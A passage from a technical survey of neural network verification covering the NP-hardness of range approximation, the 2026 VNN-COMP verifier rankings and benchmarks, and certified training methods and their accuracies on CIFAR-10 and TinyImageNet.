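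Estimating the maximum output of these shallow networks to within a constant factor is also hard. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network with one hidden layer and no biases ever has a positive output. Such a network returns 0 at the zero input, so its maximum over a box around zero is either 0 or positive. Any estimate correct to within a constant factor would distinguish these cases. Froese and colleagues show that their lower bound for exact verification with few inputs also applies to such estimates.

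### One input and four neurons per layer

Deep networks can be hard to approximate even if they are very narrow. In *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) reduce 3SAT to networks with one input between 0 and 1 and four neurons per layer. As in their work on repeatedly applied networks, they encode a truth assignment as a base-4 input, with 1 for true and 3 for false, so the assignment true, false, true becomes 0.131.

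Bournez and colleagues detect inputs with digits other than 1 and 3 by repeatedly applying a function that removes a leading 1 or 3 and returns 1 if the leading digit is 0 or 2. Starting from 0.131, the function gives 0.31, then 0.1, then 0. Once the result is 1, it stays 1. For n variables, the result after n steps is 0 for exactly the 2ⁿ numbers that represent assignments.

This function has jumps, and a ReLU network can only compute continuous functions, so Bournez and colleagues replace each jump with a steep ramp. The ramps introduce extra zeros close to numbers with too few digits. Another part of the network fills in the missing digits, so these inputs also lead to a proper assignment. With three variables and eight clauses, each ramp is about 10⁻⁷⁷ wide, but writing this width takes only polynomially many digits.

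The finished network N returns 0 for some input if the formula is satisfiable, and at least 1/2 for every input if it isn't. The maximum of ReLU(1 − 2N(x)) is then 1 if the formula is satisfiable and 0 if it isn't. Range approximation is therefore NP-hard for every δ below 1/2, even with one input and four neurons per layer. Bournez and colleagues' NP-completeness result for exact verification with three neurons per layer holds only for inputs that represent assignments. The cases of two and three neurons per layer remain open for all inputs between 0 and 1.

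In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez and colleagues extend their results on repeatedly applied networks to approximation. The task is to estimate, to within a fixed error below 1/4, the smallest output that any allowed starting point reaches within T steps. As in the exact version, the problem is NP-hard, NEXP-hard or undecidable, depending on the form of T and on whether the number of steps is limited.

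### Building an interval approximator

Suppose a polynomial-time algorithm could take any network f and build a network N that δ-interval approximates it, for some δ below 1/2. Interval analysis of N over the unit cube also takes polynomial time and returns two numbers within δ of l and u, which solves range approximation for f. Together, the two steps could solve 3SAT in polynomial time, so no such algorithm exists unless P = NP.

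The argument applies not only to intervals but also to zonotopes, linear bounds and any other method that computes bounds in polynomial time. The fact that f is already a network doesn't make the problem easier. Although f approximates itself with no error at each individual input, the bounds computed for it may still be very loose.

For the unit cube alone, building the network is exactly as hard as finding the range. Given a and b, we can build the network by clipping the output of f to [a, b] with the same nested cut-off that makes interval bounds exact on one chosen region. Clipping changes f by at most δ at any input, and the interval bounds of the new network are within δ of l and u.

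### Where the problem lies in the polynomial hierarchy

Wang and colleagues call range approximation "Δ₂-intermediate", a term that refers to the polynomial hierarchy. This hierarchy sorts yes-or-no questions by how often they alternate between "there is" and "for every". Questions in NP and coNP, which form the first level, use only one of these phrases. Second-level questions use both, starting with "there is" in Σ₂ᵖ and "for every" in Π₂ᵖ. Each higher level adds another alternation. If P = NP, the whole hierarchy equals P.

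The statement that [a, b] is the exact range of f has two parts:

- There are inputs x and y with f(x) = a and f(y) = b.
- For every input z, f(z) is between a and b.

The two parts are independent, so they can come in either order, and the question belongs to both Σ₂ᵖ and Π₂ᵖ. Wang and colleagues write Δ₂ for the intersection of these classes. They use "intermediate" to mean only that the problem is at least as hard as everything in NP and coNP and no harder than Δ₂.

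This upper bound holds if inputs have finite precision and the network runs in polynomial time. ReLU networks with rational weights don't need the precision assumption. Wurm points out that a 1985 theorem by Sontag places questions about the inputs of such a network at the level of the polynomial hierarchy given by their number of quantifier alternations, as long as the conditions are linear.

Textbooks usually define Δ₂ᵖ differently, as the class of questions that a polynomial-time algorithm can answer when allowed to call a solver for an NP problem, with each call counting as one step. This class also contains NP and coNP. It lies inside the class that Wang and colleagues use, but nobody knows whether the two are equal.

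An NP solver is enough to approximate the range by binary search. Each query asks the solver whether some input has an output of at least c. The search starts with c = 1/2, and each answer halves the interval that contains u. After q queries, the midpoint of the remaining interval is within 1/2^(q+1) of u. The same method approximates l.

| Allowed error δ | Questions for u | Questions for l |
|---|---|---|
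| 1/2 or more | 0 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 6 | 6 |
| exact, with outputs of p binary digits | about p | about p |

For a fixed δ, the number of questions doesn't grow with the size of the network. Finding the exact range takes polynomially many questions, because a network that runs in polynomial time has outputs with at most polynomially many digits.

The yes-or-no question "is [a, b] the exact range?" is in an even smaller class, DP, whose questions each combine an NP part with a coNP part. Two calls to an NP solver are enough to answer any of them. For ReLU networks, the exact-range question is also DP-complete. Let f₁ and f₂ be the networks ReLU(M − k + 1) for two formulas with separate variables. The network (2f₁ + f₂)/3 has the exact range [0, 2/3] if and only if the first formula is satisfiable and the second isn't. Recognising such pairs is a standard DP-complete problem.

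### What "strictly harder than NP" means

The abstract of the published version says that range approximation is "strictly harder" than NP-complete problems, assuming that NP does not contain coNP. Wang and colleagues are right in the sense that, under that assumption, no coNP-complete problem is in NP. But always reporting correctly whether a formula is satisfiable is also "strictly harder" in this sense, because the "no" answers settle a coNP-complete question.

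The difference therefore concerns short evidence, not running time. Given Wang and colleagues' assumptions about precision, binary search and the reduction from 3SAT together show that range approximation has a polynomial-time algorithm if and only if P = NP. The claim that interval approximators cannot be built efficiently requires only P ≠ NP, a weaker assumption than the one in the abstract.

### Small approximators

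Wang and colleagues' theorem concerns the time needed to build an approximator from a given network f, not the approximator's size. For the unit cube alone, a small approximator always exists, because clipping the output of f to its exact range takes only two more ReLUs.

A δ-interval approximator must work on every box, however, and there is good reason to think that some networks of moderate size have no small approximator of this kind. Take n inputs x for the variables of a formula, and add an input sⱼ for every possible clause j with three different variables. With γⱼ for the clause values in Wurm's network, let

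f(x, s) = ReLU(1 − Σⱼ ReLU(sⱼ − γⱼ(x)))

We can test a formula by setting sⱼ to 1 for each of its clauses and to 0 for all the others. If an assignment satisfies the formula, each clause in the formula has γⱼ = 1, so f is 1 at that assignment. If the formula is unsatisfiable, every x rounds to an assignment that makes at least one of its clauses false. That clause has γⱼ = 0, so f is 0 for every x.

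Fixing s and letting x vary over the unit cube defines a box. If N is a δ-interval approximator of f with δ below 1/2, one pass of interval analysis on this box determines whether the formula is satisfiable. A single network N could therefore decide every 3SAT formula with n variables. For 100 variables there are about 1.3 million possible clauses, and the size of f grows only in proportion to n³.

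If N also had polynomial size for every n, counting the digits of its weights, 3SAT would have polynomial-size circuits. By a classical theorem, the polynomial hierarchy would then collapse to its second level, which most complexity theorists consider unlikely. If they are right, the approximators of f must grow faster than any polynomial, and no amount of searching or training would produce small ones. Simpler functions, such as affine ones, may still have small approximators.

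### Provably robust networks for a list of inputs

Wang and colleagues end their abstract by claiming that constructing a provably robust network is hard, even when starting from a robust one. Their definition of "provably robust" doesn't support this claim. It requires only that interval analysis prove robustness on the ε-ball around each input in a set M, which they note is typically finite, such as a collection of images.

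For a finite list M, an efficient construction exists. Let f be a two-class network that is robust on M, with outputs between 0 and 1 and the class boundary at 0.5. Balls around inputs of different classes cannot overlap, because f would have to assign two classes to the points they share. Let I₁ be the sum of the ReLU box indicators for all balls in the upper class, and I₀ the sum for the lower class. The new network is

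N(x) = f(x) + K · (I₁(x) − I₀(x)), clipped to [0, 1]

where K is a number larger than any bound that interval analysis gives for f. On every ball in the upper class, I₁ is at least 1 and I₀ is 0, so the interval bounds on N are exactly 1. On every ball in the lower class, they are exactly 0. Interval analysis therefore certifies every input in M. Outside the balls, N is equal to f except in thin shells around them, which can be as thin as desired.

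The new network is of little practical use because its certificates cover only the listed inputs. On an ε-ball far from all of them, interval analysis still relies on the original bounds on f, which may be loose. The hardness theorem applies when the new network must stay close to f and have tight bounds on boxes not listed in advance.

The theorem doesn't cover training either, because training can produce any network that fits the examples and doesn't have to reproduce a given network's range. For instance, Gowal and colleagues' training method includes the interval bounds in the quantity it minimises, which favours networks whose bounds are tight on the training data. The theorem doesn't establish how accurate such networks can be.

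## Competition results: which networks verifiers can handle

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held every year since 2020, is the main source of measurements of how verifiers perform on networks that people build. The hardness theorems do not answer that question. In the 2026 main track, the winning verifier settled 3,164 of 3,373 instances, or 94%. It proved properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but the track included no language models.

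### How the competition works

An instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances. All tools read networks in the ONNX format and properties in the VNN-LIB format. The organisers run every tool themselves on rented machines of equal cost. In 2026, ten of the 13 tools used a machine with a GPU, and the other three used one with more CPU power but no GPU.

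The people who propose a benchmark also set its time limits, which normally add up to at most six hours. Fast answers earn no bonus. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so guessing raises the expected score only if the guess is right more than 93.75% of the time. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100 and no tool gets less than 0, which means a benchmark with 12 instances counts as much as one with 1,080. The main track had 24 benchmarks in 2026, for a maximum score of 2,400.

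A claimed proof counts as correct unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. For 2026, the organisers tightened the rules for counterexamples that are valid only up to a small numerical error.

### Rankings in 2025 and 2026

Seven tools competed in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). The table compares their 2025 rankings with the 2026 results from Ladner and colleagues. The scores and counts are from the 2026 main track.

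| Tool | Place in 2025 | Place in 2026 | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Incorrect results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1 | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | – | 2 | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 3 | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2 | 4 | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 5 | 5 | 1149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | 4 | 6 | 1055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
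| Bright | – | 7 | 1000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| n2v | – | 8 | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | – | 9 | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| ACT | – | 10 | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| nnenum | 6 | 11 | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 7 | 12 | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| Agate | – | 13 | 0 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

α,β-CROWN also won every year from 2021 to 2024, according to Vorobyov and Ilyushin. The main track grew from 16 benchmarks to 24 between 2025 and 2026, so scores from the two years are not comparable.

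Vibecheck was new in 2026. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, one of the competition's organisers, built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It combines known techniques: bound propagation with optimised slopes, zonotopes, star sets (which are similar to zonotopes but more flexible), mixed-integer programming, and branch and bound on a graphics processor. Vibecheck finished 65 points behind α,β-CROWN. More than half of that gap came from one traffic-sign benchmark, where Vibecheck found 22 counterexamples and α,β-CROWN found 36.

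The incorrect results include two very different faults, false proofs and counterexamples that failed the organisers' check. Agate's developer attributes its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that prepared them for output. α,β-CROWN's one incorrect result must have been a faulty counterexample rather than a false proof, because the correct answer for that instance is unknown.

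Errors on the text benchmark kept NeuralSAT out of third place. It gave 963 correct answers and 86 incorrect ones, for a total of −3,270 points and a benchmark score of 0. If it had answered "unknown" in those 86 cases, it would have scored 89.2 on the benchmark and narrowly beaten PyRAT, which placed third.

Tools can also score points for answers that aren't proofs. SobolBox samples a network's outputs, searches for their extremes with an optimiser, and reports a property as proved if the values it has found don't violate it. Its developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound". The organisers still had to count 204 of them as correct, because no tool found a counterexample.

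### Small networks that control vehicles

The next table shows what α,β-CROWN achieved on eight of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Allowed inputs | Proofs | Counterexamples | Share settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 13,000 | ranges of flight data | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | same as in 2022 | 127 | 33 | 80% |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | same as in 2022 | 139 | 38 | 88.5% |
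| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | ε from 1 to 15 colour levels | 0 | 36 | 80% |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | from one changed pixel to all of them | 18 | 0 | 100% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | ε = 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 61.5% |
| Text classifiers | 4,000 | boxes around sentence embeddings | 418 | 662 | 100% |
| SAT ReLU | 100–35,000 | all values from 0 to 1 | 50 | 50 | 100% |

Verifiers have become much faster on the ACAS Xu networks. In 2017, Reluplex needed 110 hours to prove one property for most of the 45 networks. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 instances, including that property for every network, within a limit of 116 seconds per instance. Faster hardware accounts for some of the improvement.

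Some control problems are hard for most verifiers even when the network has few inputs. In one benchmark, the tools have to determine whether a neural controller keeps a simulated quadrotor drone stable. The network has six inputs, yet only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 80 instances, and no other tool settled more than nine.

### Image classifiers

The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks use residual networks with 17 to 19 convolutional layers. The benchmark designers removed the images that plain CROWN could verify, so the shares in the table describe only the harder images and are not estimates of certified accuracy.

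The traffic sign networks are binarised, meaning that most of their weights are either −1 or 1. No tool proved robustness on any of the 45 instances. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36, and the other nine remain open.

Another benchmark, ReluSplitter, tests how much the way a network is written affects how hard it is to verify. It includes instances from earlier competitions, both in their original form and with the networks rewritten to compute the same functions with more undecided neurons. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 120 instances, while PyRAT settled 94 and Bright 82.

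### Vision transformers

The two vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, are tiny. They have two or three layers and a standard accuracy of about 60% on CIFAR-10. Even so, α,β-CROWN proved robustness for only 123 of 200 images at ε = 1/255, with a limit of 100 seconds per image.

ACT reported a proof for all 200, typically in about a second. It may have a much better method for these networks, but the results can't confirm this. The benchmark excluded images on which a strong attack had succeeded, and no tool found a counterexample for the rest, so a program that always answered "proved" would also have scored 100. The benchmark's creators warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT's result lowered α,β-CROWN's score by 38.5 points but didn't affect which tool won.

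### Random 3SAT formulas as networks

The SAT ReLU benchmark uses the hardness reduction to test verifiers. Edoardo Manino generated 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable random 3SAT formulas, with 2 to 100 variables and one to five clauses per variable, and encoded each as a network. The correct answers are known in advance, so the benchmark also exposes false proofs.

A formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with v inputs, one hidden layer of c + 2v ReLUs, and two outputs. The first output is at least 1 for a satisfying assignment. The second is positive if any input lies strictly between 0 and 1. One way to build the second output is to negate the expression Sälzer and Lange used to repair the first hardness proof and sum it over all variables, which takes two ReLUs per variable. A counterexample must have a first output of at least 1 and a second output of at most 0, so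 the counterexamples are exactly the satisfying assignments.

| Tool | Unsatisfiable formulas proved, out of 50 | Satisfying assignments found, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT, Bright | 50 | 50 |
| CORA | 50 | 49 |
| PyRAT | 39 | 50 |
| SuperSimple | 31 | 34 |
| nnenum | 3 | 28 |
| ACT | 1 | 50 |
| Agate | 1 | 0 |
| NNV, n2v | 0 | 50 |
| SobolBox | 0 | 49 |

For several tools, finding a counterexample was much easier than proving that none existed. NNV and n2v found an assignment for every satisfiable formula but couldn't prove that any formula was unsatisfiable. SuperSimple's 31 proofs deserve some caution, because it also gave incorrect results on 14 of the satisfiable formulas.

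Four tools solved the whole benchmark, and α,β-CROWN usually needed less than a second per formula. These results are consistent with the hardness theorems, which concern how running time grows with the size of the worst instances. Dedicated SAT solvers also handle random formulas with 100 variables almost instantly, although 3SAT is NP-complete. A better test would measure how quickly running time increases on much larger formulas. These should have about 4.3 clauses per variable, the ratio at which random 3SAT is hardest.

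### The largest verified networks

VGG-16 was the largest network in the 2026 competition. It classifies photographs from ImageNet and takes 150,528 colour values as input. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties. Fifteen took roughly 9 to 26 seconds each, and the other three took between 1,051 and 1,103 seconds each. Vibecheck proved one of those three, while PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved none of them. The 2025 competition also included VGG-16, in the extended track for benchmarks with fewer votes.

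These proofs don't show that VGG-16 is robust in general. Some of the properties allow changes to only one pixel, which probably fixes the state of most neurons. Ladner and colleagues don't list the size of the change next to each running time, so it is unclear how much harder the properties become to prove as more pixels vary.

The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. α,β-CROWN also settled every instance for a family of networks with up to 67 million parameters, but these networks have only two inputs and most of their weights are zero. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG-16, yet α,β-CROWN failed to settle more than a third of their instances.

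Verifiers can compute bounds for even larger networks if the bounds don't have to prove robustness. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured CROWN's memory use on a network with 4,096 inputs and a hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, or about 1.07 billion weights, but they reported no robustness proof.

### Text classifiers and language models

The competition's text benchmark, safeNLP, contains two small classifiers that could filter messages sent to a chatbot. One recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a human, and the other deals with medical questions. Each has 30 inputs and a single hidden layer of 128 ReLUs.

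The classifiers take sentence embeddings as input, which are lists of numbers computed by a separate language model, Sentence-BERT. Each property is based on variants of one sentence that keep its meaning but change characters, words or the whole phrasing. The verifier must prove that the classifier assigns the correct class to every point in the smallest box that contains the variants' embeddings.

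Such a proof covers the listed variants, but a new paraphrase may have an embedding outside the box. The verifiers found counterexamples in 662 instances, 61% of the benchmark, but a counterexample can be misleading because a point in the box need not be the embedding of any sentence. The verified network does not include Sentence-BERT.

No tool, including α,β-CROWN, proved anything comparable for a language model in the 2026 main track. Research on the problem has begun. Ladner and colleagues cite *ZonoGPT*, a 2026 preprint by Duong, Le and Nguyen, whose full title includes the phrase "towards an abstract domain for verifying large GPT models".

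### How the choice of instances affects the results

Competitors strongly influence what the competition measures. A benchmark enters the main track if at least half the participants vote for it. In 2026, the α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, although it didn't come first on three of those seven.

Benchmark creators also choose how difficult their instances are. Some remove easy instances, as with CIFAR-100, while others keep them. A benchmark of networks trained for certification deliberately includes properties that α,β-CROWN had failed to settle in 1,000 seconds, and the verifier settled 38 of the 60 instances. Such choices heavily affect the total of 3,164 settled instances, since safeNLP alone contributes 1,080.

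Teams can also adapt their tools to the benchmarks. In 2025, participants had to fix their settings before the organisers released the final test sets, but they already knew what kinds of networks and properties to expect. NNV's developers choose a different approach for each benchmark, while NeuralSAT's developers use the same settings for all of them. Ladner and colleagues list reducing this tuning as a goal for future competitions.

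Someone who runs a verifier on a new network without this preparation will probably get weaker results. SuperSimple, a simple baseline built by Konstantin Kaulen, gives a rough estimate of what a non-expert can achieve. It settled 1,551 instances, or 46% of the main track, and about two thirds of those answers were counterexamples.

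## Training experiments: how accurate certifiable networks are

Certified training makes a network easier to verify by including a verifier's bounds in the training loss. On CIFAR-10, the best certifiable networks now have certified accuracies of about 66% at ε = 2/255 and 40% at ε = 8/255. Ordinary networks classify over 99% of unperturbed CIFAR-10 images correctly, according to Hwang and colleagues.

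### Minimising a bound on the loss

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on the training examples. Let mᵢ be the score of the correct class minus the score of class i. The usual loss for classifiers, called cross-entropy, is

L = ln(1 + Σᵢ e^(−mᵢ))

where the sum runs over all rival classes. It falls whenever any mᵢ rises.

A robust network needs a low loss at the worst input in the ε-ball, but finding that input is as hard as verification. Adversarial training uses an input found by an attack instead. The loss there, L_adv, is at most the worst loss, so adversarial training minimises a lower bound. Gowal and colleagues' interval training replaces each mᵢ with its lower bound m̲ᵢ from interval analysis:

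L_IBP = ln(1 + Σᵢ e^(−m̲ᵢ))

L_IBP is an upper bound on the worst loss. For the two-neuron network g on [−1, 1], the smallest margin is 0.4, so the worst loss is 0.51. Interval analysis gives a lower bound of −0.6 on the margin, so L_IBP is 1.04.

Because an affine layer turns a radius r into |W|r, training can reduce L_IBP by shrinking the absolute values of the weights. This tightens the bounds but restricts what the network can learn. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark that compares certified training methods under equal conditions, found that certified networks have fewer active neurons.

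### Raising ε gradually

At the start of training, interval bounds are far too wide to be useful. Suppose each neuron has 1,000 inputs and random weights with a standard deviation of 0.045, a common starting point for ReLU networks. The absolute values of a neuron's weights then add up to about 36, so an input radius of 8/255 grows to about 1.1 after the first affine layer. ReLU halves this on average, and the second affine layer raises it to about 20.

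Gowal and colleagues therefore start with ε near zero and raise it over many passes through the training data. Meanwhile they minimise

κ · L + (1 − κ) · L_IBP

where L is the loss on the unperturbed input and κ falls from 1 to 0. The network first learns to classify and then gradually learns to keep its bounds tight. Later work by Shi and others shortened the schedule by choosing starting weights that keep the interval widths from growing at each layer.

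Some later methods dropped the change in κ as unnecessary. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) tested that decision by using an automatic search to tune κ together with the other training settings. The settings it found often spent more time on the ordinary loss than earlier work had. Training at a larger ε than the one used for certification also often gave better results.

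### Mixing bounds with attacks

Most recent methods combine an attack with interval bounds. MTL-IBP minimises

(1 − α) · L_adv + α · L_IBP

Setting α = 0 gives adversarial training, and α = 1 gives interval training. For g with α = 0.1, if the attack finds the worst input, the mixture is 0.9 · 0.51 + 0.1 · 1.04 ≈ 0.57. The closely related CC-IBP mixes the margins before computing the loss. SABR instead runs interval analysis on a smaller box inside the ε-ball, around an input found by an attack.

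The values these methods minimise can be smaller than the true worst loss. The certificates are still sound, because a sound verifier computes them after training, using the whole ε-ball.

Two methods from 2026 add a teacher, a network of the same architecture that has already been trained against attacks. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) introduced CC-Dist, which trains the new network to match the teacher's activations just before the last layer. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) introduced AD-CERT, which trains the new network to match the teacher's class probabilities. The new network receives an attacked image while the teacher receives the original.

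The best weight on the interval term is small. Melis and colleagues tried eight values of this weight, α, between 0.0005 and 0.05 on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. As α fell, standard accuracy and accuracy under attack rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then dropped sharply once the interval term was too weak to keep the network verifiable.

### Why looser bounds train better

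Tighter relaxations prove more about a given network. To test whether they are also better for training, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (*On the Paradox of Certified Training*, 2021) trained the same MNIST network with several relaxations and certified it at ε = 0.3. They measured tightness by how much each relaxation could certify on an ordinarily trained network over a range of radii.

| Relaxation used in training | Tightness | Certified accuracy |
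|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox (exact affine layers, intervals for undecided ReLUs) | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN, with intervals for hidden neurons | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

Jovanović and colleagues call this the paradox of certified training. Tightness itself cannot be the cause, because hBox is never looser than intervals and so certifies every input that intervals certify on the same network. The best weights for hBox must therefore certify at least as many inputs as the best weights for intervals, but training with hBox didn't find such weights.

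One reason is that some bounds jump when the weights change slightly. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, give an example with one neuron:

y = ReLU(x + w) + 1, for x in [−1, 1]

DeepPoly, which is equivalent to CROWN, uses the lower line 0 when w ≤ 0 and the line x + w when w > 0. Its lower bound on y is therefore 1 for w ≤ 0 and w for w > 0, so it drops from 1 to 0 as w rises past 0. If training minimises this bound starting from w = 0.5, it lowers w towards 0, and a step that reaches or passes 0 raises the bound to 1. The slope there is zero, so training cannot move w back above 0. Interval analysis gives the bound 1 + ReLU(w − 1), which has no jump.

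DeepZ had the lowest certified accuracy even though its lines change continuously with the weights, so jumps don't explain every row of the table. Jovanović and colleagues therefore also consider sensitivity, meaning how irregularly the loss responds to small changes in the weights. A sensitive loss has many local minima in which training can get stuck.

Balauca and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the loss at the current weights with its average over weights perturbed by a little Gaussian noise. This smoothing removes jumps and flattens shallow local minima, but the noise level matters a great deal. On one small network, a standard deviation of 0.000001 left an unwanted minimum in place, 0.00005 removed it, and 0.0005 made the loss almost flat.

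Smoothing made DeepPoly more accurate than interval training. With ordinary gradients, interval training reached a certified accuracy of 91.23% and DeepPoly 90.04%. With the faster of two smoothing methods, intervals reached 90.46% and DeepPoly 91.88%. This is good evidence that the paradox comes from optimisation, because only the way of minimising the loss changed. But the best smoothed result was only 0.65 percentage points above the best ordinary one, so removing the paradox improved accuracy little in this test.

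### Certified accuracy in 2026

The 2026 verifier competition includes a benchmark based on six networks trained with MTL-IBP. Ladner and colleagues report α,β-CROWN's results on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. CNN-7, a seven-layer convolutional network, is the standard architecture in this field.

| Dataset and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
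|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Of the 60,000 verification tasks, 2,994 timed out, so some certified accuracies may be well below the true robust accuracies. At ε = 2/255, the true robust accuracy is between 66.0% and 72.6% for the CNN-7 and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wide version. The wide network has a much lower certified accuracy but could be the more robust of the two. At ε = 8/255, timeouts are too few to matter much, and the CNN-7's true robust accuracy is at most 36.8%.

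The next table compares the CNN-7 results with others from 2026 and with SortNet, an older architecture whose outputs cannot change quickly as the input changes. Each cell gives standard accuracy followed by certified accuracy.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP, competition benchmark | 83.54 / 66.04 | 57.19 / 35.49 | 41.21 / 27.81 |
| MTL-IBP, tuned by Kaulen and colleagues | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.18 / 35.27 | 39.75 / 30.67 |
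| AD-CERT | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 28.19 |
| CC-Dist, mean of six runs | 81.59 / 64.43 | 55.18 / 35.05 | 43.86 / 27.61 |
| SortNet | 67.72 / 56.94 | 54.84 / 40.39 | 25.69 / 18.18 |

Small differences in this table mean little. De Palma gives 95% confidence intervals of ±0.24 percentage points for CC-Dist's certified accuracy at 2/255 and ±0.50 at 8/255. Melis and colleagues report certified accuracies of 35.84% and 35.60% for AD-CERT at 8/255 in two of their comparisons. The methods also used different verifiers and time limits.

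Accuracy falls further on harder data. On ImageNet reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, CC-Dist averaged 28.62% standard accuracy and 14.12% certified accuracy at ε = 1/255.

### How much of the progress is real

Researchers often tune a new training method more carefully than the older ones they compare it with. *CTBENCH* used the same training schedule and certification method for every training method and tuned each one systematically. Almost all of the training methods beat their published results, and the advantage of recent ones shrank considerably.

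Kaulen and colleagues tuned for standard and certified accuracy at once. For each method and setting, they trained 300 configurations and kept those that no other configuration beat on both measures. At 8/255, tuning raised CROWN-IBP's standard accuracy from the 46.29% published in 2020 to 55.11%, but its certified accuracy only from 33.38% to 33.77%.

Certified accuracy at this radius has barely improved for ReLU networks since 2021, when plain interval training reached 34.97%. The best figure in the table above, AD-CERT's 35.84%, is less than one point higher. Results at 2/255 have improved much more, from 52.85% for interval training in 2021 to 66.04% for the competition's CNN-7.

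Published figures are probably also too high, because researchers commonly choose training settings by their results on the test images. Kaulen and colleagues did the same to keep their results comparable, but they repeated their CIFAR-10 search with separate validation images. The resulting networks nearly always did worse on the test set. Some of that difference may be due to less training data, since the validation images came from the training set.

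Verification takes up much of the computing time in such studies. Certifying the selected MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. A limit of 100 seconds cut this to 208 hours and led to the same choice of best networks.

### Networks trained against attacks

Comparing certified networks with adversarially trained ones shows how much accuracy a network loses when it must be certifiable as well as robust. Melis and colleagues report results for both types of training on the CNN-7. Accuracy under attack is the share of images on which AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, fails to cause an error.

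| Dataset and ε | Training | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Adversarial | 99.43% | 93.83% | about 0% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | AD-CERT | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Adversarial | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
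| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

The estimates of "about 0%" come from only ten images per network. De Palma tested similar adversarially trained networks on 500 images each and certified 1.2% at 2/255 and none at 8/255. On TinyImageNet at 1/255, however, the verifier certified 17.4%, so certified accuracy isn't always near zero for adversarially trained networks.

At ε = 8/255, AD-CERT's standard accuracy is about 20 points lower than the adversarially trained network's, but its true robust accuracy is at most about six points lower. The adversarially trained network's robust accuracy cannot exceed 41.99%, and AD-CERT's cannot be below 35.84%. Most of the gap between 36% and the 99% accuracy of ordinary networks therefore remains even when a network of this size is not trained to be certifiable.

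### Lipschitz-bounded networks

Another way to certify robustness is to build a network whose outputs cannot change quickly as its input changes. Computing the Lipschitz constant of a given ReLU network is NP-hard, but a designer can choose neurons that guarantee a small constant.

For example, a neuron can store a vector w and output the maximum-norm distance between w and its input. If no input coordinate changes by more than ε, this distance changes by at most ε. The next layer's inputs then change by at most ε, and so on up to the class scores. The correct class's score can fall by at most ε and any other score can rise by at most ε, so the prediction is robust if the correct score exceeds every other score by more than 2ε at the original input. Computing this certificate takes a single run of the network, and the guarantee holds with certainty.

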